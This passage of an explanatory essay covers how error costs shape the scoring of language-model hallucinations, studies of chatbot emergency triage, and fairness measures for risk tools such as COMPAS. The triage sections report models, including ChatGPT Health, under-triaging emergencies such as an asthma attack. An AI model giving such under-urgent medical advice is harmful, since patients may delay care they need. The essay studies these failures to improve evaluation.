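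The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if a right answer earns one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test came from cautiously declining questions rather than from having less knowledge.

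Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust. In February 2026 they tried this with four leading models and a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard made every model look worse. GPT-5, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, although with a penalty of 1 its score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two.)

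Telling a model the penalty does not make its confidence accurate. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

Training a model to follow a stated threshold has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure to a detail of the training method. The method has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong and half abstain, the results are −1 and +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the model gets no signal about the size of the penalty. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards to keep the largest penalties from dominating.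 As the accuracy that users asked for rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did respond to the stated penalty, but its accuracy fell well short of 90%. With the matching penalty of 9, an answer that is right 81% of the time loses 0.9 points on average.

Some current tests do penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a factual test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

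The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct. Fable 5.2 scores about 57% (12 out of 21) and the best models score 4%. The very small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model that refused every question would score zero, so a low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful.

Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can even lower a model's score when it gives one more correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Take a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions out of 100. If it turns one abstention into a correct answer, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, because the 12 wrong answers are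 now divided by 20 incorrect or missing responses instead of 21. Its contribution to the index falls from 10.04 points to 10.00, whereas one more correct answer always raises the net score.

### When people disagree about the costs

All of this depends on a cost ratio, and people often disagree about what it should be. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly distinguishes facts, which a model should never make up, from code, where an attempt that may fail can still be useful. Even people doing the same job may face different costs. In a small second sample, Elliott and colleagues found that academic forecasters' errors implied nearly equal costs in either direction, while the errors of forecasters in banking and industry implied less equal costs.

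Anyone who declines to choose a cost ratio still uses one implicitly. An agency that minimizes squared error weights errors in both directions equally, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy gives no penalty for wrong answers. These implicit ratios are often harder to defend than a rough guess.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. The table gives the cost per payment at four ratios, first for each system as it stands and then at its best adjustment.

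| Cost ratio | A as it stands | B as it stands | A adjusted | B adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32 | $20 | $32 | $8 |
| 2.5 | $56 | $50 | $48 | $12 |
| 5 | $96 | $101 | $60 | $15 |
| 10 | $176 | $201 | $72 | $18 |

Officials who favour ratios of 2.5 and 5 will choose different systems if the agency cannot adjust them. If it can, they should all choose B, and need only argue about the size of its margin. A moderate mistake in the margin adds little to the cost. Setting B's margin for a ratio of 5 raises the cost by about 8% if the true ratio is 10, and by about 7% if it is 2.5. If the true ratio is 5, removing B's bias without adding a margin raises the cost by about 60%.

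In yes-or-no decisions, the disagreement affects only the cases between the two thresholds. An official who puts the ratio at 2 would approve households above 33%, and one who puts it at 10 would approve those above 9%, so they disagree only about households between 9% and 33%. A system that can tell most households apart will leave few in that range. The disagreement is harder to limit when the ratios differ enormously or when the two kinds of error fall on different people, as they do in criminal justice.

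Kalai and colleagues accept that nobody could agree on one correct penalty for wrong answers across all uses of language models. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rewarding models that can follow any threshold. This makes a test fair without settling how bad a wrong answer is. It helps less in ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper, users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. The model then has to use a default threshold, which its developer has usually chosen for everyone.

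## Emergency triage by language models

People who ask a chatbot how soon they need to see a doctor rely on a default threshold of this kind. Under-triage, advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, can be fatal. This makes it far worse than over-triage, which mostly wastes time and money, though it also crowds emergency departments.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that advises consumers on symptoms and how urgently to act on them. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 case descriptions. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers collected 960 responses by running each description under 16 conditions, which varied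 the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious.

Three physicians set the right answer on a four-level scale. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, and Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables give the results by level:

| Right answer | Responses | Too urgent | Correct | Not urgent enough |
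|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 83 | 45 | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 1 | 119 | 8 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 35 | 123 | 2 |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | – | 31 | 33 |

The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only home care. It told most of the over-triaged patients to see a doctor within weeks and sent none of them to an emergency department.

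### Errors that balance overall but not by severity

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect a "central-tendency bias", a pull towards the middle of the scale. Averaging the errors can hide this bias completely. For example, if the levels are numbered 1 to 4 and a system always reports a severity halfway between the truth and the midpoint, 2.5, its errors are +0.75 at level 1, +0.25 at level 2, −0.25 at level 3 and −0.75 at level 4. If the four levels are equally common, these errors are symmetric and average zero, even though the system underestimates the severity of every emergency and overestimates it for every patient who could stay at home.

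When the evidence about a patient is noisy, the estimate with the lowest mean squared error generally lies between what the evidence suggests and the average case. A designer who minimizes squared error can therefore end up with a system that underestimates how urgent emergencies are.

Of ChatGPT Health's errors in the table, 119 were too urgent and 43 were not urgent enough. These totals depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose, so the imbalance doesn't by itself show that the tool is cautious. If the study had included 211 emergency responses instead of 64, with the same miss rate, both totals would have been about 119 with no change in the tool's behavior.

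The two headline rates are weaker evidence of a general pull towards the middle than they appear. Errors on emergencies can only be under-triage, and errors on home-care cases can only be over-triage, because these levels are the ends of the scale. The tool could err in either direction only on the two middle levels, and there most of its errors were away from the middle. On the 24–48-hour cases, 35 of its 37 errors were towards the emergency department, and on the cases that could wait weeks, eight of its nine errors were towards staying at home.

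A model can under-triage and over-triage at similar rates overall but still under-triage high-risk cases more often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on 150 responses from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, to questions about breathing problems. The model under-triaged in 4.7% of responses and over-triaged in 5.3%. Four of its seven under-triage errors were among the 50 high-risk responses, a rate of 8%.

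The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health also comes from only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the tool missed none of 128. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of 17%. A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* objected that changing the patient's details barely affected the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the model 960 times. This is the problem of correlated errors again, since 16 near-copies of one case add little information beyond the first. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool.

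### Recovering the cost ratio behind a decision

A model that misses emergencies may fail to recognize them, or it may recognize them but not refer the patient. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases to try to separate the two. They asked a model in one query for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or actions, and in a separate query for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department.

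They then fitted a logistic curve to the decisions to estimate the chance of a referral at each stated probability. The model's effective threshold, t, is the probability at which it is as likely to refer as not. The earlier threshold rule then gives the implied cost ratio, (1 − t)/t. A model with a threshold of 20% behaves as though a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and one with a threshold of 80% behaves as though it were a quarter as bad.

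Yamin and colleagues measured diagnosis separately, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their main analysis included 64 emergency cases and 512 others, and left out 384 borderline cases for which physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. GPT-5-mini (the model behind ChatGPT Health) and three stronger models scored 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers added textbook cases and counted the borderline ones as emergencies, the scores were 0.88 to 0.94.

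The models' decisions differed much more than their rankings did. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The other model families caught 94–100% of emergencies and sent 12–28% of the other patients unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the larger set of cases, the share rose by roughly 30%, and unnecessary referrals increased marginally.

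They conclude that much of the under-triage reflects an unstated preference against unnecessary referrals, and not just poor diagnosis. However, a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same false-alarm rate. They also could not test the product itself, because the version in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

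The first caveat has a stronger implication than they draw from it. Catching more emergencies with no extra false alarms is an improvement at every cost ratio, so a preference for saving resources, however strong, cannot explain why a model would fail to do so. They also recovered the default ratios of 18 model configurations, including GPT-5-mini, and all of them leaned towards safety. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, because it shows that leaving the priority unstated is not enough to make a model under-triage. Something else about the product, its instructions or the test must have contributed.

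High AUROC scores are also weaker evidence of good diagnosis than they look. In the main analysis, 288 of the 512 non-emergencies needed at most a doctor's visit within weeks, so more than half of the comparisons were between an emergency and a fairly mild case. A model could do well on these and still struggle to tell a dangerous asthma attack from one that can wait until tomorrow.

The recovered ratio also depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities, which Yamin and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated in most models. Suppose a model refers patients once it puts the risk at 40%, but only 20% of the patients it rates at 40% turn out to be emergencies. The stated probability implies a ratio of 1.5, but the actual frequency implies a ratio of 4. A hospital can partly avoid this problem by choosing a threshold that works well on its own reviewed cases, as Yamin and colleagues suggest,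 provided the model still ranks patients correctly.

### Whether models follow stated costs

If the problem is an unstated priority, stating it should help, but models differ in how well they follow a stated priority. Yamin and colleagues tested instructions with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the ratios closely over most of the range. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the instructions called for.

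Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, found that models behaved much less reliably. They gave four Qwen and Llama models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient had a high or low risk of diabetes. They stated 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in three equivalent wordings.

A model that understands how serious each mistake is should move towards "high" when a missed diagnosis goes from twice as serious as a false alarm to 20 times as serious, and towards "low" when the false alarm becomes the more serious mistake by the same ratios. Its answers should also shift in the right order at the ratios in between. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both tests: the two larger models with the original wording. Both models failed with either paraphrase. Most of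 the failing combinations moved the same way whichever mistake had become more serious, as if responding to the size of the number and not to what it measured.

Liu and colleagues found that the models' internal activity encoded both the patient's risk and which type of error was worse, but the models did not reliably combine the two. Risk could be read from this activity with an AUROC of about 0.83, similar to that of conventional classifiers.

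These results limit Yamin and colleagues' conclusion more than they contradict it. Liu and colleagues used a different medical task and tested older, mostly small models that did not reason before answering. Yamin and colleagues also gave the model more help by stating the cost of each mistake and telling it to minimize the expected cost. But they did not test paraphrases of the cost instruction, and paraphrasing was enough to make even the larger models fail in the diabetes study. A hospital that adds a sentence about priorities to its prompt should therefore check that the decisions change as intended.

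### How the answer format changes the errors

The original study made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and told it to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (May 2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues examined the internal activity of three small open models to see where this format has its effect. They trained simple classifiers to tell from that activity whether a case might need emergency care. While the model was reading the case, the classifiers scored an AUROC of at least 0.95, whether the model was going to answer with a letter or in its own words. Just before the model answered, the score had fallen to about 0.8 for one model and to chance for another.

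This suggests that some apparent failures arise when the model selects an answer, after it has encoded how urgent the case is. It doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifiers found. When the researchers altered related internal features, at most two of 60 answers changed. Free text raised the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 72% but lowered another's from 82% to 72%, so no one format is better for every model.

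Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in a companion study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six leading models the vignettes behind the 52% figure, without the variations in patient details. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of emergencies. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter.

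In every free-text miss, the scorers had placed the model's advice in the 24–48-hour category. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scorers had to assign this advice a single urgency level, which left out the instruction about high readings. Free text can also produce fewer misses than multiple choice. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they answered freely. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation rescues performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger test.

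The format does not explain all the errors, since the models mostly failed to send the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department in every format, including eight times out of 12 with the original prompt. The clinician who audited the answers doubted that this patient needed to go, so these misses may reflect a disputed correct answer as much as poor diagnosis or a misplaced priority.

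Yamin and colleagues inferred their implied cost ratios from yes-or-no answers, but consumers usually receive a few paragraphs of advice. If the wording of the answer can raise under-triage from 21% to 50%, a ratio inferred from one format may not describe the model's behaviour in another.

### The direction of error across models

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is broader, comparing 12 models on 527 clear-answer cases from five public datasets. The models answered each case both by choosing an urgency level and in ordinary conversation, where another model judged how urgent the advice was. The table shows five of the 12 models.

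| Model | Correct level chosen | Over / under, choosing a level | Over / under, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% / 7.1% | 2.5% / 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% / 2.5% | 6.8% / 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% / 16.5% | 3.6% / 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% / 8.5% | 4.9% / 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% / 15.4% | 2.5% / 35.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini are almost equally accurate when they choose a triage level, but Gemini tends to over-triage while GPT-5-mini tends to under-triage. Gemini, which recognized 260 of the 262 emergencies, is the better choice for anyone who thinks under-triage is at least as bad as over-triage.

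Claude Opus 4.7 is a harder test of the two criteria, because it has both the fewest errors and the most balanced ones but can still be a worse choice for triage than Gemini. If under-triage is r times as bad as over-triage, however many levels the error spans, the weighted error total per 100 cases is 7.7 + 7.1r for Opus and 18.2 + 2.5r for Gemini. Gemini's total is lower once r exceeds about 2.3, and at a ratio of 5 it is about 31, compared with 43 for Opus.

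Llama 3.3 70B erred towards the middle more clearly than ChatGPT Health did. It over-triaged 84% of the cases that needed only home care, and it chose the 24–48-hour level far too often, assigning it to many milder cases and some emergencies. As a result, it made almost no errors on cases that belonged at that level, and it would have scored highly on an evaluation limited to those cases.

In conversation, all 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. Linzmayer and colleagues found that models often opened with less urgent advice, such as contacting a doctor, and later listed the reasons to go to an emergency department. Part of the change may again come from scoring conditional advice as a single level, but a worried patient might stop reading after the first recommendation.

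### What a triage evaluation should report

An accuracy score combines under-triage and over-triage, which have very different consequences, so an evaluation should report each separately at every level of severity. It should also give the number of distinct scenarios at each level, because sixty-four responses that describe only two illnesses are a narrow sample of emergencies.

Readers can use the rates at each level to adjust for how common emergencies are among their own patients, which can change which system is best. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies with 10% false alarms, while another system might catch 94% with 28% false alarms. In Yamin and colleagues' main analysis, where one case in nine was an emergency, the second system is better if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If only one case in 100 is an emergency, a missed emergency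 has to be more than about 39 times as bad. Many people would still accept that ratio for a life-threatening illness, but they would need to justify it.

Yamin and colleagues recommend testing a model at a range of priorities and reporting the whole trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. If it is tested only at its default, a good model can look unsafe because its threshold is wrong, and a wrong threshold is much easier to fix than poor diagnosis. Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the test with several wordings of each priority.

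Evaluators should also test more than one answer format and record when advice is conditional. In a test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers made the advice to go to the emergency department depend on information the model did not have. A test that ends after one message cannot show what the model would have said next. The researchers propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask about a glucose reading and then give its final recommendation.

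Evaluators should report how they defined an error and how far clinicians agreed on the right answers. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17%, and the lowest may partly reflect a stricter definition based on harm. Linzmayer and colleagues set aside 217 of their 914 cases because emergency physicians disagreed too much about them. In those cases, a model's answer may be less urgent than one doctor's but match another's, so calling it under-triage assumes that the first doctor is right.

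## Fairness: which groups and which people bear the errors

A triage evaluation can count every missed emergency and false alarm without recording who suffered them. Errors that balance across a population can still run in opposite directions in different groups, as they did for the tenants and homeowners. This can happen even when the groups differ in size. Suppose 80% of the households in a benefit scheme live in cities and 20% in the countryside. If the system overpays each city household by $5 a month and underpays each rural one by $20, the average error is 0.8 × $5 − 0.2 × $20 = $0.

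A system's overall bias is the average of its biases in each group, weighted by group size. A small error in a large group can therefore cancel a large error in a small one, so an overall bias of zero protects minorities least.

### Four ways to compare groups

For yes-or-no predictions, comparing groups is harder, because there are several error rates to choose from. Take a tool that flags prisoners who are likely to fail on parole:

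- *Equal false positive rates* means that, among people who would succeed, the tool wrongly flags the same share in each group.
- *Equal false negative rates* means that, among people who would fail, the tool misses the same share in each group.
- *Predictive parity* means that the same share of flagged people fail in each group, so that a flag is equally reliable for both.
- *Treatment equality* means that the ratio of false negatives to false positives is the same in each group.

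The last term comes from *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), which uses invented parole figures to show how these measures can give different results.

| | Women | Men | Men, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail / succeed on parole | 500 / 500 | 1,000 / 500 | 1,000 / 500 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
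| Flagged people who fail | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| False negatives to false positives | 200 : 200 | 400 : 200 | 200 : 200 |

In the first two columns, the tool has the same error rates for women and men. But twice as many men fail, so the tool misses twice as many failures among men, and neither treatment equality nor predictive parity holds. The adjustment in the last column restores treatment equality but makes the false negative rates unequal. It also assumes a better tool, one that catches 200 more failures with no extra false alarms. Lowering the threshold alone would normally flag more of the successes too.

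Berk and colleagues call the ratio of the two error counts a "cost ratio" and read the men's 2:1 as meaning that false positives are twice as costly for them. So far, "cost ratio" has meant a ratio that someone chooses before setting a threshold. But the men's ratio doubled only because more men fail, without anyone having to weigh the two errors differently.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Many US states have used it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as high risk. The records show new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes, but "reoffending" will refer to both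 for now.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| High-risk labels that proved right | about 63% | about 59% |

The last row follows from the other three. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants had a high-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

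Both sides described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by simple algebra. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of high-risk labels that prove right. As shares of the whole group, the correct labels come to p(1 − FNR) and the false alarms to (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct label. So

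(1 − p)FPR = p(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups that differ only in their reoffending rates, 51% and 39%. Its false positive rate is (0.51/0.49) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6, or about 42%, in the first group and about 26% in the second.

The tool's designers can choose which measure differs between the groups, but they can't make all of them equal. If they hold the false positive rate at 26% in both groups and keep high-risk labels equally reliable, the tool has to miss about 63% of reoffenders in the first group, against 40% in the second. If they equalise both error rates, a high-risk label is right 71% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. Apart from trivial cases, all three measures can be equal only if the groups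 reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

These gaps matter when a label changes how someone is treated. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a heavier penalty than low-risk ones. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a high-risk label adds 30 days in jail, the COMPAS figures imply that black defendants who would not have reoffended spend an average of 6.6 more days there than their white counterparts. The gap in false positive rates also persisted among defendants with few prior offences who were charged with minor ones, so it did not come only from those with long records.

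### What the ratio of errors can reveal

Knowing that the measures conflict doesn't settle which one matters. The law professor Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness mostly concerns what to do to them. She would look at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. (This differs from treatment equality, which compares counts. In the parole example, her ratio is 1:1 for both women and men.)

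Hellman starts from the fact that every decision rule trades one kind of error against the other. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, while airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. We can describe such a rule by how much evidence it requires or by the balance of errors it accepts. If courts convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, people would call it unequal treatment. Hellman thinks that accepting a different balance of errors for each group is also unequal treatment, because it gives less weight to the interests of one group's innocent members. For COMPAS, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

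The ratio also depends on who is in each group. Suppose a court's records put every defendant's risk of reoffending at either 70% or 30%, and these risks are exactly right. The court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%, whatever their group.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People at 70% risk (all detained) | 60 | 30 |
| People at 30% risk (all released) | 40 | 70 |
| Expected to reoffend if released | 54 | 42 |
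| False positives | 18 | 9 |
| False negatives | 12 | 21 |
| False positive rate | 39% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 22% | 50% |

The pattern is much like that of COMPAS, with a ratio of about 1.8 for group X and 0.3 for group Y. But the court uses the same threshold for everybody, so it gives needless detention and missed reoffending the same relative weight in both groups. We therefore can't conclude from the ratio alone that a court values one group's liberty less.

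Hellman accepts this. She points out that if police arrested the first 100 people they met, the balance of errors would be quite different from the balance among people they had good reason to suspect, even under the same standard of proof. She treats error ratios that differ between groups as a reason to investigate, particularly when one group has suffered discrimination. The data may exaggerate that group's risk, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, as when children leave inferior schools early and a court later counts their lack of education against them.

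Scholars also disagree about whose interests belong in the comparison. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Hellman discusses, would count every member of a minority group whom the policy affects, including potential victims, because much violent crime occurs within racial groups. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Less-prepared men who never took the exam may benefit because they face weaker competition for jobs, but that does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. Her reply seems right about fairness between the people scored, but a government deciding whether to use such a tool at all would still want to know how it affects potential victims.

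### The case against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Long (2020) goes further in *Fairness in machine learning* and denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. In his main example, a teacher grades two classes of 30 students, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. The first class has 20 papers that deserve an A, and the second has 10. In each class, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives should have been As. The first class gets 10 Bs, two of them wrong, and the second gets 20, four of them wrong. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in the first class wrongly receive a B, compared with 40% in the second.

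A student in the second class complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that the student has no reason to wish he had been in the other class, because the same teacher would have applied the same standard to the same paper. Long argues that if being in one group gives nobody a reason to prefer the other, nobody has grounds to complain of unfairness between them. If the teacher had graded the first class more harshly, giving 12 Bs, three of them wrong, the student would have good reason to prefer the second class, even though its false positive rate would still be much higher, at 40% against 15%.

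Long thinks fairness does require that the threshold reflect how bad each error is for the people concerned, and that scores mean the same thing in each group. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for black defendants, detaining everyone with an 8 would expose the black defendants to twice the chance of needless detention. That would be equivalent to openly using a lower threshold for them.

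Equalising false positive rates can require unequal thresholds. In the example of groups X and Y, the court would have to detain all 30 people in Y at 70% risk but only about 24 of the 60 people in X at the same risk. It would release the other 36, about 25 of whom would reoffend.

The same adjustment can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Long imagines a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of arrest, where a false positive is a payment to someone who did not need it. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk got paid.

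Long's argument is persuasive about thresholds, but its first step depends on what we hold fixed. If the student's paper stays the same, changing classes doesn't affect his grade. But if he knows only that he deserves an A, and not how his paper looks to the teacher, he should prefer a class where 10% of A students get the wrong grade to one where 40% do. One teacher with one standard can produce both rates only because the A papers in the second class look more like B papers.

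In group X, 18 of the 46 defendants who would not reoffend have records that put them at 70% risk, compared with nine of 58 in group Y. The court applied the same rule to everyone, but the 18 can still complain that the facts it collects do a poor job of telling them apart from people who will reoffend, and that this happens more often in their group. Better information might reduce that problem, but a different threshold would not.

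Hellman prefers a similar remedy, which is to let a tool use race to determine which other facts count. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black defendants, and a tool that ignores race would count it for both groups. She distinguishes this from setting a different cut-off for each race, which she thinks US law forbids. She also agrees with the legal scholar Sandra Mayson that the gap would matter less if a high-risk label led to support instead of detention.

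The gap between arrests and crimes is a more serious problem for COMPAS than its unequal error rates. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one and 60% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 36% and 24%. If the tool scores each resident at their neighbourhood's recorded rate, its scores will match the arrest data perfectly, so it will pass Northpointe's test. Yet a court that detains everyone who scores above 30% will detain everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, even though the residents are equally likely to reoffend. Long thinks COMPAS probably has a similar problem. He would correct the risk estimates directly, because equalising false positive rates would reduce this bias only by coincidence.

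Hellman and Long therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both think unequal error rates can result from differing reoffending rates alone, but may also be a symptom of something worse. Long adds that a high false positive rate can itself do harm, for example if each needless detention hurts a community more when it has already had many. A court should then raise the threshold for that community because the errors do more damage there, not to equalize error rates.

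### How totals hide unequal treatment

Whichever measure an auditor chooses, the result depends on which decisions they group together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million job applications that software from a single vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a separate model for each position recommends them or not. Across all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines call for scrutiny when this ratio is below 0.8.

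The results were worse when measured position by position. About 11% of positions fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by more than chance would explain, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. A favourable result for one position does not help someone the software rejected for another.

These figures compare recommendations rather than errors, because the data do not show who would have done the job well. They also cover only applicants who reported their race. But the same arithmetic applies to error rates, so errors that balance over the vendor's whole business can still be lopsided for each job.

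Even if a hiring tool has equal error rates across groups for every job, its errors may be spread unevenly among individuals. If it wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in each group, it could reject different people at each employer or the same people at every employer.

### Predictions that change with retraining

Some of these individual errors depend on little more than luck. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) studied AI for medical diagnosis and found that small changes in training could alter a patient's prediction even when the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable, which it calls *predictive multiplicity*. Such a patient's result depends on which of several equally good models the hospital installed.

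Group measures can shift in the same way. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reviews research in which fairness scores varied substantially between training runs because of randomness in training. A system that narrowly passes a fairness test could therefore fail it after its developers retrain it on the same data.

The number of people this affects varies a good deal. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied the tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 simple scoring models with nearly the same accuracy in training and similar gaps between groups, and tested them on people released in 2019. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, whereas in a large set of models that are each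 wrong in about 35% of cases, that figure could be as low as 54%. Most of the disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

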